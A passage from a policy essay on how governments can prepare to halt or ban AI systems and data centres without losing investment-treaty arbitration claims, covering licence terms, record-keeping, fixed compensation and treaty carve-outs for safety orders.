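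Timing is another obstacle, because Vattenfall's tribunal took seven months to form, longer than many suspensions would last. Some treaties let investors use the Stockholm arbitration rules, under which an emergency arbitrator should decide within five days. In 2014 an emergency arbitrator ordered Moldova not to cancel an investor's bank shares. But states can ignore such orders. In 2009 a tribunal told Ecuador to stop seizing the French company Perenco's oil over a disputed tax, and Ecuador kept seizing it.

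### Preparing for a halt

Governments can reduce the risk of a claim in advance. The simplest way is to reserve the power to halt a system, and list the events that would trigger a halt, in the operating licence and any contract for land or electricity. An owner that has accepted those terms would struggle to argue that it expected uninterrupted operation. The list should be fairly specific, because a right to halt any system for any reason would not excuse an arbitrary order.

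Officials who want to attract data centres should talk to the officials who may want to halt those centres. Germany's quick reversal of the 2010 extension gave Vattenfall its best argument about broken expectations. A government seriously considering limits on powerful AI systems should not sign a fifteen-year operating guarantee with an AI company. If it does, the contract should exempt safety orders from the guarantee.

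A law can treat owners unequally even if its wording is the same for everyone. Like the 13th Amendment's transfer rule, an AI law that let owners move banned work to other approved systems would favour companies that already had such systems. The government should check for this effect before it passes the law.

Good records would have helped both India and Germany. Germany cited safety at Krümmel only once it was in court. Before a halt, the responsible agency should write down the danger, the alternatives it rejected and any expert dissent. If the evidence is secret, the agency should prepare a version that arbitrators can read and keep track of who could testify years later.

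The government could also fix compensation in advance. It might pay nothing for a suspension of up to three months, nothing to an owner that had hidden test results, and the unrecovered construction cost after a permanent ban. If it banned a data centre that cost 2 billion euros three years into a five-year working life, the government would owe 800 million euros, somewhat less than the lost profits in the earlier example. Each side would know the amount before construction started, although the owner could still ask arbitrators for more. Fixed terms could also prevent disputes in the national courts, like the Danish case over Huawei equipment that Xu reported.

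However, guaranteed compensation makes it less risky to invest in systems that a government may have to ban. Governments can limit this problem by paying only for construction costs or by requiring owners to pay into a fund while they operate. Guaranteed compensation is still probably better than leaving the amount open, because a government that fears an unknown bill may wait too long to act.

### Taking AI safety out of treaties

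Some governments have excluded tobacco measures from investment arbitration. Under the CPTPP, a trade agreement among mostly Pacific countries, a member can refuse to arbitrate an investor's claim over tobacco control. Refusing blocks the investor's claim, but the treaty's other obligations still apply, so the investor's home state could start a dispute between governments.

AI is harder to define than tobacco. McLaughlin abandons a technical definition of AI and relies on the wording of proposed laws. A carve-out for anything a state calls an AI measure could cover taxes on data centres or rules on chatbots' political output. It would be safer to limit the carve-out to orders that a named authority issues, with published reasons, to prevent serious harm to life, security or essential services.

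One objection to such a carve-out is that governments would use it to protect local companies. The danger is real in AI because many governments want a national champion and can easily find some safety concern about a foreign competitor. In *S.D. Myers v. Canada* (2000), Canada had banned exports of toxic waste on environmental grounds, but the tribunal found that the ban was mainly intended to protect Canadian waste companies from an American rival. A broad carve-out would have prevented the rival from bringing its claim.

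Supporters can reply that a carve-out need not cover discriminatory measures. The 2015 trade agreement between China and Australia works roughly this way. It bars investors' claims over non-discriminatory measures for public health, safety or public order, and the two governments can consult before a case continues. Under such a carve-out, a foreign AI company could still sue if a state halted its system and left a similar domestic one running.

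This answers most of the objection, but arbitrators would still have to decide whether the measure was discriminatory, so a government could spend years defending a genuine safety order. The tax rules in some American treaties offer an alternative. Under them, an investor cannot claim that a tax is an expropriation if both governments agree within six months that it is not. A similar rule for AI halts could work between friendly countries, but a government is less likely to give up its own company's claim against a rival country.

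A carve-out also protects a state only under the treaties that contain it, so an AI company could avoid it by restructuring early through a country whose treaty lacks one. A government that wants reliable protection would therefore have to renegotiate many treaties, starting with those that cover the countries where AI companies and their investors are based.
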